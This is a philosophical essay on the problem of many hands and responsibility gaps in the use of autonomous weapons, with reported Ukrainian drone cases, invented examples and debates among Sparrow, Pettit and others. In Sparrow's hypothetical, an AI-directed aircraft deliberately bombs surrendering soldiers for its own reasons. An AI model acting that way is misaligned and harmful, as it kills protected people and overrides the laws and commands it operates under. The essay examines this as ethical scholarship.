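# Collective responsibility and the problem of many hands in the use of autonomous weapons

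## What is the problem of many hands, and why do autonomous weapons raise it?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many people contribute to any attack. Engineers choose the training data, officials test and buy the system, intelligence staff describe the area, a commander sets the task and an operator launches the weapon. If it then kills the wrong people, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible, because each person did only a part and perhaps none of them controlled the outcome. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The problem is older than computers and also arises in ministries, companies and hospitals. The war in Ukraine seems to have recently produced a new kind of case.

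### Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. In August The New York Times reported that no human had picked the object the drone was attacking. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that article, gives the presumed sequence. An operator programs the drone to fly to a site such as a petrol station. Near the site, onboard software picks the final target, for instance propane tanks, from the kinds of object it was trained to recognize. According to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, this drone dived towards the station but hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded.

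The evidence that the drone chose its target itself is fairly good, but all of it comes from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators examined wreckage from several drones of the same type and found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so the experts could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they said showed what the system was trained to attack. But the wreckage that Times reporters saw came from two other drones, which had failed to explode, and the wreckage of the one that killed does not appear in the article. Rzeczpospolita points out that the missing antennas prove little by themselves, since a drone on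 a pre-programmed route doesn't need them either. The claim therefore depends mostly on the Ukrainian interpretation of the code. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold up, the strike is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

Accounts also differ over what the operators chose. In Meduza's version, the operators chose the site and the software chose the tanks. The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that they programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at the station. That would mean humans made more of the decision, though he adds that they still "selected a target category, not a victim". People who accept the same forensic findings also describe the machine differently. The colonel who commands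 Zaporizhzhia's air defences told reporters that machines were now making the decision to strike. A drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the system a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Much of the philosophy below depends on which of these two descriptions is right.

An earlier case may have occurred in Ukraine. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, said that about two years before, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, ten quadcopters had searched a strip of the front in what he called "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their recognition software found. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the drones flew three to five kilometres in roughly ten minutes and then went fully autonomous, and the operators saw no video and could not intervene.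 Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. No recording of the attack exists, so the deaths were inferred from what the piloted drones found. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes, and Ukrainian policy forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

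Military writers sort weapons by where the human stands in the "loop" of finding a target, choosing it and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has approved. Most drones with machine vision in Ukraine have worked this way, with the operator picking the target and software taking over for the last stretch of the flight. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can call off the attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. The last two kinds count as autonomous under the definition above, because neither waits for a human to act before attacking.

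The labels are imprecise. A weapon can move from one category to another in flight, for example when jamming cuts the link to its operator or when it flies out of range. "Out of the loop" also describes only the minutes after launch. It leaves out everyone who acted earlier, and their actions determine much of what an autonomous weapon does.

### Many hands

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government policy, he wrote, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson still thought individuals could be responsible, and he proposed judging them one at a time, by asking whether an official's act or omission made a difference to the outcome and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected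 putting all the blame on the person at the top, who may have known nothing. He also rejected blaming the whole organization, which he thought excused everyone inside it. He was strict about excuses, and did not clear an official who signed a document merely because someone else would have signed it anyway.

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, and colleagues later defined the problem more precisely in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2012). They say it occurs when a collective can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its individual members can. On their account, a person can reasonably be blamed only if they were capable of moral agency, contributed causally, did something wrong, could have known what would follow and were free to act otherwise. In a large organization, each member may fail a different condition. For example, one may have been free to act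 but not known what would follow, while another knew but had no authority. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, describes the problem more loosely as a morally problematic gap in how responsibility is distributed within a collective.

In Thompson's version of the problem, there may well be a guilty official, but outsiders struggle to identify that person. The 2012 definition describes cases in which no such person exists, which other philosophers call responsibility voids. The phrase "problem of many hands" is best used for the broad difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed, which leaves open whether true voids exist.

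Autonomous weapons make the problem of many hands worse by removing the final human check on a target. Many people already contribute to an ordinary air strike, and pilots have killed the wrong people because they relied on someone else's target list. But a soldier with a rifle can check at the last moment whether the man in front of him is a combatant, so everyone else can blame him, whatever went wrong earlier. With an autonomous weapon, software identifies the target, and the people who built and tested that software months earlier never see the target. People still choose the categories of target, the areas and the times, but whether those choices fit the situation on the day depends on facts known to different people in different offices.

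A weapon with little or no data link may also leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal, which makes it hard to reconstruct who decided what. The journal lists engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state among those who might be held responsible. In the Zaporizhzhia case, the list could also include the resellers who got Nvidia minicomputers into Russia, where the company does not sell them.

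### The responsibility gap

A second problem is often given the same name but has a different cause. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), started from the principle that we hold people responsible for a machine only so far as they can control it, and that control requires being able to predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning while in use can end up following rules that no programmer wrote and no operator knows. Its maker cannot predict its behavior even in principle, so blaming the maker would be unjust. Matthias thought society must then either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

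Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, turned a similar thought into an argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated artificial intelligence which deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. The machine has reasons for doing it, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Had a human done it, we would call it a war crime. The argument then goes:

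1. Fighting a war justly requires that we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it brings about.
2. For a death that an autonomous weapon causes, the candidates are the people who programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. Blaming the programmers is unfair. They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack wrong targets, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less its choices are theirs. Sparrow compares them with parents, who do not answer for what their grown children do.
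4. Blaming the officer is unfair as well, because the officer's order did not determine which targets the machine would choose.
5. Blaming the machine is empty, since nothing we could do to it would count as punishment. It cannot suffer.
6. So nobody can justly bear responsibility for the death, and it is wrong to send such a weapon to war.

Most critics dispute step 4. An officer who fires artillery towards a village is responsible for the shells that fall short, even though nobody could predict where each would land, and critics see no reason to treat sending out an unpredictable drone differently. Sparrow anticipates this objection and allows that officers might take on the risk in the same way, but he thinks this treats the machine as an ordinary weapon. If it really does choose its own targets, he argues, the officer is being held responsible for the machine's decision. This reply has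 some force for the aircraft in his story, which weighs reasons, but much less for a drone that matches camera images against propane tanks, if the specialist from Kharkiv has described it correctly.

Step 2 is more interesting here because Sparrow considers the candidates for responsibility one at a time, and all of them are individuals, human or artificial. He leaves out the armed force that wrote the requirement, accepted the test results and trained the officer, as well as any group of people taken together.

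The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap can each occur without the other. A responsibility gap is a harm that seems to call for blame although no one is fit to be blamed, because a machine's own processing determined what happened. Matthias's gap would arise even if a lone inventor designed, built, tested and launched a weapon whose behaviour could not be foreseen. Thompson's problem of many hands arises without any learning machine when a committee of twenty approves an air strike based on a bad map. Real attacks with autonomous weapons can involve both problems at once, which is probably why people confuse them.

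### The demand for human control

If the problem is that nobody controlled the killing, the obvious remedy is to require human control. The British campaign organization Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and states took it up from 2014 in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing paper for the organization. They wrote that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and also for a person to press a fire button whenever a computer prompts it, with no clear awareness of what is going on. Meaningful human control thus means the degree and kind of human control over a weapon that morality or law is said to require, but the phrase does not specify how much that is. Philosophers have since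 tried to define the required control, most influentially with two conditions called tracking and tracing. The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which it uses in its directive on autonomous weapons.

The talks have produced no binding rules so far. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted that the experts received no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A week earlier, Castellanos-Jankiewicz had criticized the experts' latest text. It covers human control before and during deployment, but once jamming cuts the link, only what people did before launch still matters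 for liability, and the text assigns none to the companies that build the systems. This raises the problem of many hands again, because a great many people contribute to the work done before launch.

### Kinds of responsibility

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "responsibility" in several senses. Anything that made a difference to an outcome, even a snowstorm, can be causally responsible for it. People are morally responsible for what they did if they are fit for praise or blame for it, which usually requires some knowledge and some freedom. Legal responsibility is whatever a court or a body of law assigns by its own tests.

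Blame and liability differ as well. Blame is a reproach that presupposes a fault. Liability is an obligation to pay, repair or undergo a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it without fault. For example, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if nobody in the factory was careless. Conversely, an officer may deserve blame for something that breaks no law.

### Four farmers in the snow

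News reports leave out most of what one would need in order to assign blame. An invented case can fix the facts.

A loitering weapon, a flying munition that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, is sent to search a 10-by-10-kilometre area for mobile missile launchers. It searches for 40 minutes in falling snow. Once it is too late to call it off, it mistakes a convoy of tractors for launchers and attacks, killing four farmers. Six people contributed to the attack.

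| Person | Part in the attack | What the person can plead |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Trained the recognition software on images with no snow scenes | Testing exists to catch such omissions |
| Tester | Recorded that in snow the weapon takes tractors for launchers | The fault was found and written down |
| Procurer | Waived a retest | Sending the weapon out in snow was someone else's decision |
| Analyst | Knew that tractors were in the box | Nothing suggested that tractors were at risk |
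| Commander | Set the box and knew that it was snowing | Nobody had said what snow does to the weapon |
| Operator | Launched, and could abort only in the first ten minutes | Nothing was wrong during those ten minutes |

Anyone who knew these three facts would have been warned: snow was falling, tractors were in the box, and this weapon mistakes tractors for launchers in snow. Suppose none of the six knew all three. The Operator was on the loop for ten minutes and out of it for the remaining thirty.

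The farmers would probably be alive if the Designer had included snow, the Procurer had insisted on the retest, the Analyst had mentioned the tractors to someone who knew about the fault, or the Commander had waited for better weather. Causal responsibility is therefore easy to find, but blame is harder to assign. The pleas in the table vary in strength. The Procurer's looks weak, and one may ask what the Tester did with the record after writing it. But each plea has some merit, and an advocate for any of the six could say a lot about the part the other five played.

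The machine's unpredictability doesn't explain much either. The weapon's own processing produced the mistake, but the Tester had already recorded that same mistake. If no test could have found it, the case would be closer to Matthias's responsibility gap. But people in the armed force had, between them, everything they needed to prevent the deaths.

There are three views about who is responsible for what happened to the four farmers. An individualist will say that at least one of the six people involved is responsible, and that an honest inquiry with access to the files would find out which. It might be the Procurer, for waiving a retest that safety required, or the Commander, for not asking what the weapon does in bad weather. A second view is that several of the six are jointly responsible. They took part in a common undertaking, so they share responsibility for its outcome with each other,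 but not with any further agent above them. A third view is that the organization itself is responsible, because it had the test result, the intelligence and the weather report, its procedures failed to bring them together, and it sent the weapon out. This view makes sense only if an armed force can act, know and be at fault, and it does not necessarily clear the six of responsibility.

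## Does dividing the work leave deaths for which no individual is responsible?

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a group can decide to do something terrible even when every member behaves well. If he is right, there are true responsibility voids, cases in which even the honest inquiry that individualists rely on would find nobody to blame.

### The strike board

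Pettit's example is a committee of three in an employee-owned firm that must decide whether to cut pay to finance workplace safety measures. A board of three officers deciding whether to launch an autonomous weapon could have the same structure. Under its rules, the officers vote on three questions, but not on the launch itself, and they launch only if a majority answers yes to each question.

| Officer | Is the target military? | Is the expected civilian loss within limits? | Is the weapon reliable in these conditions? | Should we launch? |
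|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each question passes by two votes to one, so the board launches. But every officer thinks that one of the conditions fails, so all three would have voted against the launch if asked about it directly. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal theorists already knew of a closely related problem, the doctrinal paradox, which can arise when a court decides a case element by element.

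If the weapon then kills civilians, Pettit would say that we can blame only the board. Each officer answered every question honestly and, given those answers, was against launching. But the board as a body accepted all three conditions and acted on them. Pettit also worried that if we let groups off, people could organize their affairs so that nobody ever had to answer for the harm they did together. Whether a board can bear blame at all depends on the theory of group agents that Pettit developed with Christian List.

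The votes alone don't establish a void, though. If the launch was wrong, at least one of the three conditions was false (unless the rules left out something important). A condition passes only if two officers vote for it, so two officers got a question wrong that mattered. Suppose the weapon was unreliable in that weather, but officers B and C voted that it was reliable. If they hadn't read the test report, they are to blame in the ordinary way. Pettit's conclusion holds only if their mistake was reasonable.

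### Could each officer have stopped it?

Even if all the mistakes were reasonable, the philosophers Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), deny that the officers escape responsibility. They hold a person responsible for an outcome, or for some feature of it, if three conditions are met:

1. Agency: the person can act intentionally, make plans and tell right from wrong.
2. Causal contribution: what the person did was one of the causes of the outcome.
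3. Avoidance: the person had a reasonable alternative that would have made it less likely that they contributed.

They use the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", to judge causal contribution. Under this test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act.

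The officers on the strike board clearly meet the agency condition, and they also pass the NESS test. Between them they cast six yes votes, two on each question. Under the board's rules those six votes were enough for a launch, and each was needed for its question to pass. A simpler test would give the same answer here, since any officer could have stopped the launch by changing a single yes to a no.

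The NESS test is more useful when the vote isn't close. Suppose all three officers had answered yes to everything. No officer could have stopped the launch alone, so each could argue that their vote made no difference. But any two officers' votes were enough for a launch, and both votes in such a pair were needed. Each officer belongs to such a pair, so all three count as causes.

The remaining issue is avoidance. Officer A could have voted no on all three questions. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) analyze a hiring committee with the same structure and find that three noes are the only ballot that does everything a voter can to prevent a yes. However the other two members vote, three noes will block the decision whenever some other ballot would. None of the officers voted that way, so all three are responsible for the launch, and there is no responsibility void.

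Officer A believes the target is military, so A can vote no on that question only by misstating that belief. Pettit assumes that committee members should answer honestly. Braham and van Hees think that members may reasonably vote strategically, and they call Pettit's case a normative void because the void exists only if some moral rule forbids strategic votes.

Armed forces have good reasons for such a rule. Other staff may rely on the board's finding that a building is civilian, and investigators may later treat it as evidence. Still, it would be strange to excuse an officer for a killing because preventing it meant giving a false answer. Real officers also have more options than the officers in the model. Officer A could have told the other two that A was against launching, and they would have discovered that nobody wanted to launch. A could also have asked for a vote on the launch or refused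 to sign. If A could have done any of this and did nothing, having answered honestly is a poor excuse. It is a much better excuse if the officers sat in separate rooms, filled in forms with three boxes and learned the result after the launch, though whoever designed the forms may then bear some responsibility.

### When voids can arise

Duijf and Van De Putte found that some voting procedures can produce voids once strategic voting is allowed. In their counterexample, three experts advise a government on a farming policy. The government will adopt the policy only if it creates no significant inequality among farmers and if the experts give matching answers on whether there will be a food surplus and whether the country needs one. All three answer that there will be no inequality, that there will be a surplus and that the country doesn't need it, so the government drops the policy. An expert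 who wanted to save it would have had to make the answers on surplus and need match, but which vote does that depends on how the other two vote. Because no other ballot would have been safer in every case, each expert has done as much as anyone could to avoid the rejection, and nobody is responsible for it.

This can't happen on the strike board, because a military target, a tolerable loss and a reliable weapon each count in favour of launching whatever the answers to the other questions. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that no pattern of votes leaves a void when every criterion counts in a fixed direction like this. They assume that members may cast any ballot, understand the rules and have no idea how the others will vote. If strikes by autonomous weapons do leave voids, the voting rule is probably not the reason.

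Ignorance is a more likely reason. Braham and van Hees describe epistemic voids, in which everyone involved has a false but justified belief about the situation and so sees no chance that acting differently would help. They consider such cases too peculiar to worry about in committees, but admit that this reassurance isn't convincing outside them, where most of the work behind an autonomous weapon happens. Committee members hear the same briefing, whereas the six people in the farmers' case worked in different offices at different times. The Commander may have inferred from the weapon's approval that snow made no difference, which was a false but perhaps justified belief. But for an epistemic void, all six would need an equally good excuse, and the Procurer, who waived the retest, doesn't seem to have one.

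Voids can also come from failures of coordination. Braham and van Hees imagine two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither had a better choice, so neither is responsible. Two military units that lose radio contact could fail in the same way with much worse results, although someone might be responsible for the lack of a fallback plan.

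Braham and van Hees also prove a general theorem about decisions with at least three possible outcomes. A procedure is complete if it never leaves a void, so that someone is responsible for every feature of whatever happens. It is uniform if everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for exactly the same features. According to the theorem, a procedure can be both complete and uniform only if it has a dictator, one person who can force any outcome regardless of what the others do. When people share power, some combination of their choices will lead either to a void or to what Braham and van Hees call fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

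Their example is a department that has to hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

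The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the combination of choices that causes the problem may never occur in practice, and the proof allows features of an outcome that nobody cares about, though it doesn't need all of them. Braham and van Hees conclude that we should design procedures without voids and accept fragmentation. But in the farmers' case, the Procurer may then be responsible for the weapon being in service without a retest, and the Commander for its flying in snow. An inquiry would have to decide how much each fact matters, and Braham and van Hees expect people who want to avoid blame to dispute any such decision.

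### Voids and deficits

Pettit begins with a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. Pettit calls the result a deficit in the accounting books. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, points out that in such cases some people usually are responsible for part of what happened. However, their shares of responsibility seem to add up to less than the harm calls for. It is therefore worth asking how much of the harm any proposed culprit's fault accounts for.

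Pettit makes up the deficit by blaming the group, but some groups can't be blamed. Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps* (2019), asks which kinds of responsibility we can attribute to which kinds of group. By a gap she means a case where we can't attribute to a collective all the responsibility that we might want to, whether or not a machine is involved. She distinguishes causal responsibility, moral responsibility and prospective responsibility, which is a duty to bring something about in future. She also distinguishes three kinds of collective:

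- Diffuse collectives, such as all the people and firms that use plastic, have neither a common goal nor a way of deciding together.
- Teleological collectives, such as the plastics lobby, have a common goal and respond to each other, but they have no procedure for making decisions as a group.
- Agential collectives, such as companies and states, have such a procedure.

Collins thinks all three kinds of collective can be causally responsible. For instance, plastics users as a group cause the Great Pacific garbage patch, since it would exist whichever firms and consumers belonged to the group. But in her view only agential collectives can be morally responsible or have duties, because only they can make decisions that are not just the sum of their members' decisions. She also requires that the group's procedures allow members to present moral reasons to it, and that the harm result from how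 the group works rather than from one employee acting beyond their role.

Collins agrees with Pettit about the discursive dilemma, so she would presumably blame the strike board, provided that its procedures allow it to consider moral reasons. An air force has a decision procedure too, but many of the people behind an attack may be outside the air force. For example, the Russian armed forces and the resellers of the minicomputers in their drones don't form a single organization. If some blame remains after each has taken its share, there is no larger group agent to take the rest.

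### The bombing raid

Individualists can also look for someone further back who should have fixed the procedure. One such argument imagines a dozen pilots, fighting in a just war, who bomb an enemy town that contains a military stronghold. The planners have worked out the least damage that will achieve their aim. But because of a typing error in an administrative order, each plane carries three times as many bombs as the planners expected, and the officer who should have checked the order has suddenly fallen ill. Standing orders require pilots to release every bomb, and the punishment for disobeying is harsh. Fog hides the damage from the pilots, and enemy jamming stops them from checking their orders by radio. Thousands of civilians die, and it is hard to find anyone who did anything worse than make a typing error.

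Individualists reply that people owe more care when they act as part of a group, because they can do and prevent more harm. Someone buying a single replacement car part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously, but a manufacturer buying a million of them can't. Some members also have the knowledge and authority to change how the group works. They have what might be called caretaker duties, like those of parents towards small children, because a group can't be relied on to take moral care by itself. In the bombing raid, somebody let an important check depend on one officer's health, and somebody wrote an order to drop every bomb, with no allowance for mistakes. These people are probably at fault, even if the pilots are innocent.

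The same reasoning applies to the strike board, where somebody decided that the officers would never vote on the launch itself. In the farmers' case, somebody ran a testing system that did not require anyone to report a known fault to the commanders who would use the weapon. This seems to me the strongest individualist reply to Pettit because it explains why nobody at the scene looks guilty, since whoever was at fault had finished their work long before.

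It covers the whole harm only if the flaw in the procedure was predictable. The first plane crash from a strange combination of causes may be excusable, but a second crash from the same causes probably isn't. How much care someone owes also depends on the stakes, so running a bomber force without a second checker is more than a modest fault when an error could kill thousands of people. A more serious difficulty is that a procedure may have many caretakers. If successive committees have amended it for forty years, perhaps nobody ever had both the knowledge and the authority to repair it, and the problem of many hands recurs among the caretakers.

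### Commanders and risk

It is easier to identify a commander than whoever wrote a procedure. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) replies to Matthias and Sparrow, who argued that commanders can't be responsible because they don't control what an autonomous weapon does. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if the commander can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if the order is given and doesn't occur otherwise.

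If a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, the commander controls whether the compound is bombed. If the order is instead to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, the commander doesn't control whether the weapon hits any particular target, because in very similar circumstances it might have attacked something else or nothing. But the commander does control whether the weapon goes out, and so whether people in the region are at risk of a mistaken attack. Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, but he is obviously responsible for the death.

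The commander, unlike the killer, may have good intentions. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders rangers to attempt a risky rescue, in which the injured climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander has to answer for taking the risk, even if taking it was right. Whether a commander also deserves blame depends on factors such as the evidence available and whether the decision was negligent or reckless.

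This is a good reply to the responsibility gap, because the commander chose to expose people to the risk, however the machine reached its decision. The reply is less helpful with the problem of many hands. Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for the risk and not for the particular bombing. He also assumes, for simplicity, that people in a military hierarchy control separate domains, while in the farmers' case several people's choices combined to produce the same deaths. He expects commanders to know roughly how large the risk is, because armed forces test their weapons and tell commanders how likely malfunctions are.

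Anyone who sends out a weapon that selects its own targets knows they are taking some risk, but the risk in the farmers' case was far greater than the Commander had been led to believe. The Commander could perhaps have asked about snow. If asking would have been pointless, or if nobody could reasonably have expected the Commander to ask, then either someone else is responsible for the extra risk or nobody is. Himmelreich leaves open what difference it makes that a military organization decides collectively.

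Wood (2024) argues more broadly, in a short reply to Isaac Taylor's paper on collective responsibility and artificial intelligence, that despite the hype about autonomous weapons, there will almost always be one or more people who are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deployment decisions and everything that follows from them. If so, some individual is responsible for every part of the harm. Himmelreich quotes a similar-sounding United States Army regulation, under which commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. But having to answer for everything is different from being at fault for everything. The Commander obviously sent out the weapon that killed the farmers, and their families can demand an explanation from the Commander, but it doesn't follow that the Commander deserves blame for the Procurer's waiver.

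Wood's claim is more convincing about Zaporizhzhia. If the Ukrainian experts are right, someone sent a drone that picks its own targets to a petrol station in a city. Whoever sent it should have known that people would be there, and that fault is clear without finding a forgotten test report.

### Does artificial intelligence add a new problem?

Most of these arguments would apply equally to a weapon without artificial intelligence. In *Uncovering the gap* (2025), Llorca Albareda argues that the responsibility gap attributed to new AI systems reduces to one of two older problems, depending on what kind of agency we think the systems have. Either we look for a responsible individual and face the problem of many hands, or we stop looking for one and accept that collectives can be responsible agents.

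The farmers' case fits this well, because people had already found the fault that killed the farmers, and the difficulty is dividing the blame among those people. The lone inventor of an unpredictable weapon is harder to fit in, because he or she has no colleagues or organization to share the blame. Himmelreich would hold the inventor responsible for taking the risk, which resolves much of the puzzle without appealing to many hands or collectives. So the reduction probably fails as a claim about every possible machine. It is much more plausible for the weapons that armed forces actually use, since large organizations develop, buy and deploy them. Anyone who then prefers to blame the organization has to show that an armed force is an agent.

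## Can an armed force be an agent that responds to reasons?

People say that an air force bombed a bridge, and philosophers who believe in group agents think this can be literally true. On their view, an air force is an agent because it has a procedure for making decisions, and those decisions belong to the organization even when no single officer would have made them. They don't claim that it has feelings, or a mind separate from the people in it.

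### Decision procedures

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company is an agent because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart that fixes who may decide what and rules that determine which decisions count as the company's. Armed forces have both. If a colonel orders an air strike within her authority and in line with policy, the air force has attacked, which would not be the case if she shot a neighbour in a quarrel.

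In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count anything as an agent, whatever it is made of, if it has beliefs and aims and reliably acts on its beliefs to achieve its aims. A group qualifies if its procedures produce reasonably consistent beliefs and aims and its members act on them. The group's beliefs may differ from its members' own, as with the strike board. List and Pettit argue that we can hold such an agent responsible only if it also faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is which, and has the control needed to choose.

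Collins sets three conditions for a collective to be an agent. Its members must be committed, at least tacitly, to following its decision procedure. That procedure must work differently from any one member's way of deciding. And carrying out the decisions must require members to act. An army clearly meets the first and third conditions, but the second is less certain in a hierarchy. If a general ignored his staff and decided everything alone, the army's way of deciding would just be his own. Normally, staff work determines which options reach the general and what he learns about them, so the army's way of deciding isn't simply his.

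A moral agent needs more than this. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, lists the capacities to deliberate, to understand one's actions and their likely results, to evaluate one's reasons, and to act on that reflection. She argues that states and other formal organizations can have these capacities, and calls such organizations institutional moral agents. She also criticizes international relations scholars who defend the agency of states by trying to show that states resemble people in every respect, including consciousness. In her view, an organization can have duties without resembling a person that closely.

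### Guidance control

Judging whether such an agent controls what it does requires an account of control, and the most widely used one comes from the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In one of their examples, a learner steers a car to the right. If she had tried to go left, her instructor would have used a second set of controls to turn right. The car would have gone right whatever she did, but she was the one who steered it. Fischer and Ravizza say she had guidance control, and that this is enough for responsibility. Braham and van Hees would disagree, because they hold a person responsible only if that person could have acted in a way that made their contribution less likely.

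Guidance control is control by a mechanism that recognizes reasons, including moral ones, and adjusts conduct to them. In a person, the mechanism is usually ordinary practical reasoning. Fischer and Ravizza require two things of it:

- Receptivity: it recognizes a wide range of reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that others can understand.
- Reactivity: it can change what the person does because of such reasons.

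Fischer and Ravizza set a high standard for receptivity and a very low one for reactivity. The mechanism only has to react, in some possible situation, to a good reason for acting differently, because we blame people who see what is right and do wrong anyway. Suppose a commander knows that farmers are in the search area and launches anyway. If he would have held back had his own troops been there, he can react to reasons, and he is to blame for ignoring this one. A commander who couldn't grasp why the farmers' deaths mattered would fail the receptivity test. They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which for them involves the agent accepting that others may fairly blame him for what it produces.

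### From one head to many

Some defenders of collective responsibility apply this account to armed forces that use autonomous weapons. They argue as follows:

1. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if it had guidance control over it.
2. For guidance control, what matters is whether a mechanism that responds to reasons produced the outcome. The mechanism doesn't have to sit in one person's head.
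3. Organizations can have such mechanisms, made up of rules, offices and the people who fill them.
4. Armed forces are good candidates, because their hierarchies exist to keep command working in the confusion of combat.
5. Armed forces will almost always use autonomous weapons within these hierarchies.
6. So an armed force can control what its autonomous weapons do, and we can hold it responsible even when no individual had that control.

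The second premise is plausible, since receptivity and reactivity are defined without reference to a brain. Even the ownership condition has a counterpart in organizations, which can publicly accept responsibility for the results of their procedures.

To support the third premise, defenders use an example from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson. Three men stand on a shore while ten children drown. Each man can swim out and save one child, but two men together could launch a heavy raft and save all ten. No man alone has a duty to save all ten, because none of them can, but the men together do. The defenders say that if the men launch the raft, the mechanism that responded to this reason was the group's. But the men are strangers with no decision procedure. An individualist could say, without positing a group agent, that each man had a duty to offer the others help with the raft and that they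 then shared the credit. The example shows that several people can do what one can't, but to show that a group can respond to reasons as an agent, it would also have to give the group a decision procedure.

The fifth premise depends on what it means to supervise a weapon. Defenders compare an armed force to a magazine editor, who is responsible for every page, even those she never read, if she did her job with proper attention to reasons. They call this kind of control oversight, and it covers what one fails to stop as well as what one does. They compare a commander who releases a weapon with no oversight at all to one who lets loose trained war dogs that then attack civilians, and they hold him responsible for the release.

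The loitering weapon that killed the four farmers falls between the magazine and the dogs, because the Operator could abort only at first. Any control the force had over the last thirty minutes came from what it did before launch.

The argument's defenders also assume that groups can recognize moral reasons and be proper targets of anger and blame, and ask what would follow for autonomous weapons if that is true. Whether it is true of real armed forces depends on how they work.

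### Rules, lawyers and targeting boards

Rules of engagement are orders about when soldiers may use force. They let an armed force turn a general reason, such as the value of civilian lives, into instructions that thousands of people follow. In 2009, for example, General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses in Afghanistan because civilian deaths were turning Afghans against the foreign troops. A force can also loosen its rules. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary since January 2025, promised generals and admirals an end to "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

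Lawyers are supposed to give an armed force legal reasons. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, and the United States, which never ratified the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers also advise commanders on particular strikes. Whether a force responds to their advice depends on what happens when a lawyer objects. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons that calls for legal reviews within ten days after lawyers receive the necessary information, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo gives officials a new reason to avoid rejecting requests, although ten days may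 be enough to review a simple system and delay can also get people killed. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon has also fired the military's top lawyers, according to The Intercept (2026).

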